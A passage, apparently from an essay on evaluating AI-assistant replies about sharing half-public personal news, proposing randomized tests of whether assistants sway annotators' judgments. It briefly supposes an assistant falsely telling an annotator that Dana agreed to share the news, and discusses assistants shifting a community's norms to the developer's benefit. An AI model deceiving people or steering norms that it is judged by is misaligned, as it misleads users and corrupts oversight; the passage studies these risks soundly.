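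Some of that evidence would hold whichever verdict is right. If an assistant falsely told an annotator that Dana had agreed to share the news, the annotator was misinformed no matter which reply is better. A developer could also test whether people meet Vallentyne's requirement that they respond to the act itself and not merely to their surroundings. The developer would randomly assign people to an assistant that argues for reply A or one that argues for reply B, with the same facts available to both groups. If 80% of the first group and 45% of the second then prefer A, many of the judgments depend on which assistant people got. The developer can discount such judgments without deciding which reply is more appropriate.

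This test works if the standard is what suitable people would judge, but not if a community sets the norm by accepting it. An accepted custom can be binding even if its origin is arbitrary, as with the side of the road people drive on. If its software made an office more open about illness, the office would really have a more open custom.

The remaining objection is about fairness, because the developer benefits if people come to expect less discretion, which would make its assistant look more discreet. Before the staff start using the assistant, the developer could ask them to decide how it should treat half-public news, and keep to their answer until the staff choose to change it.
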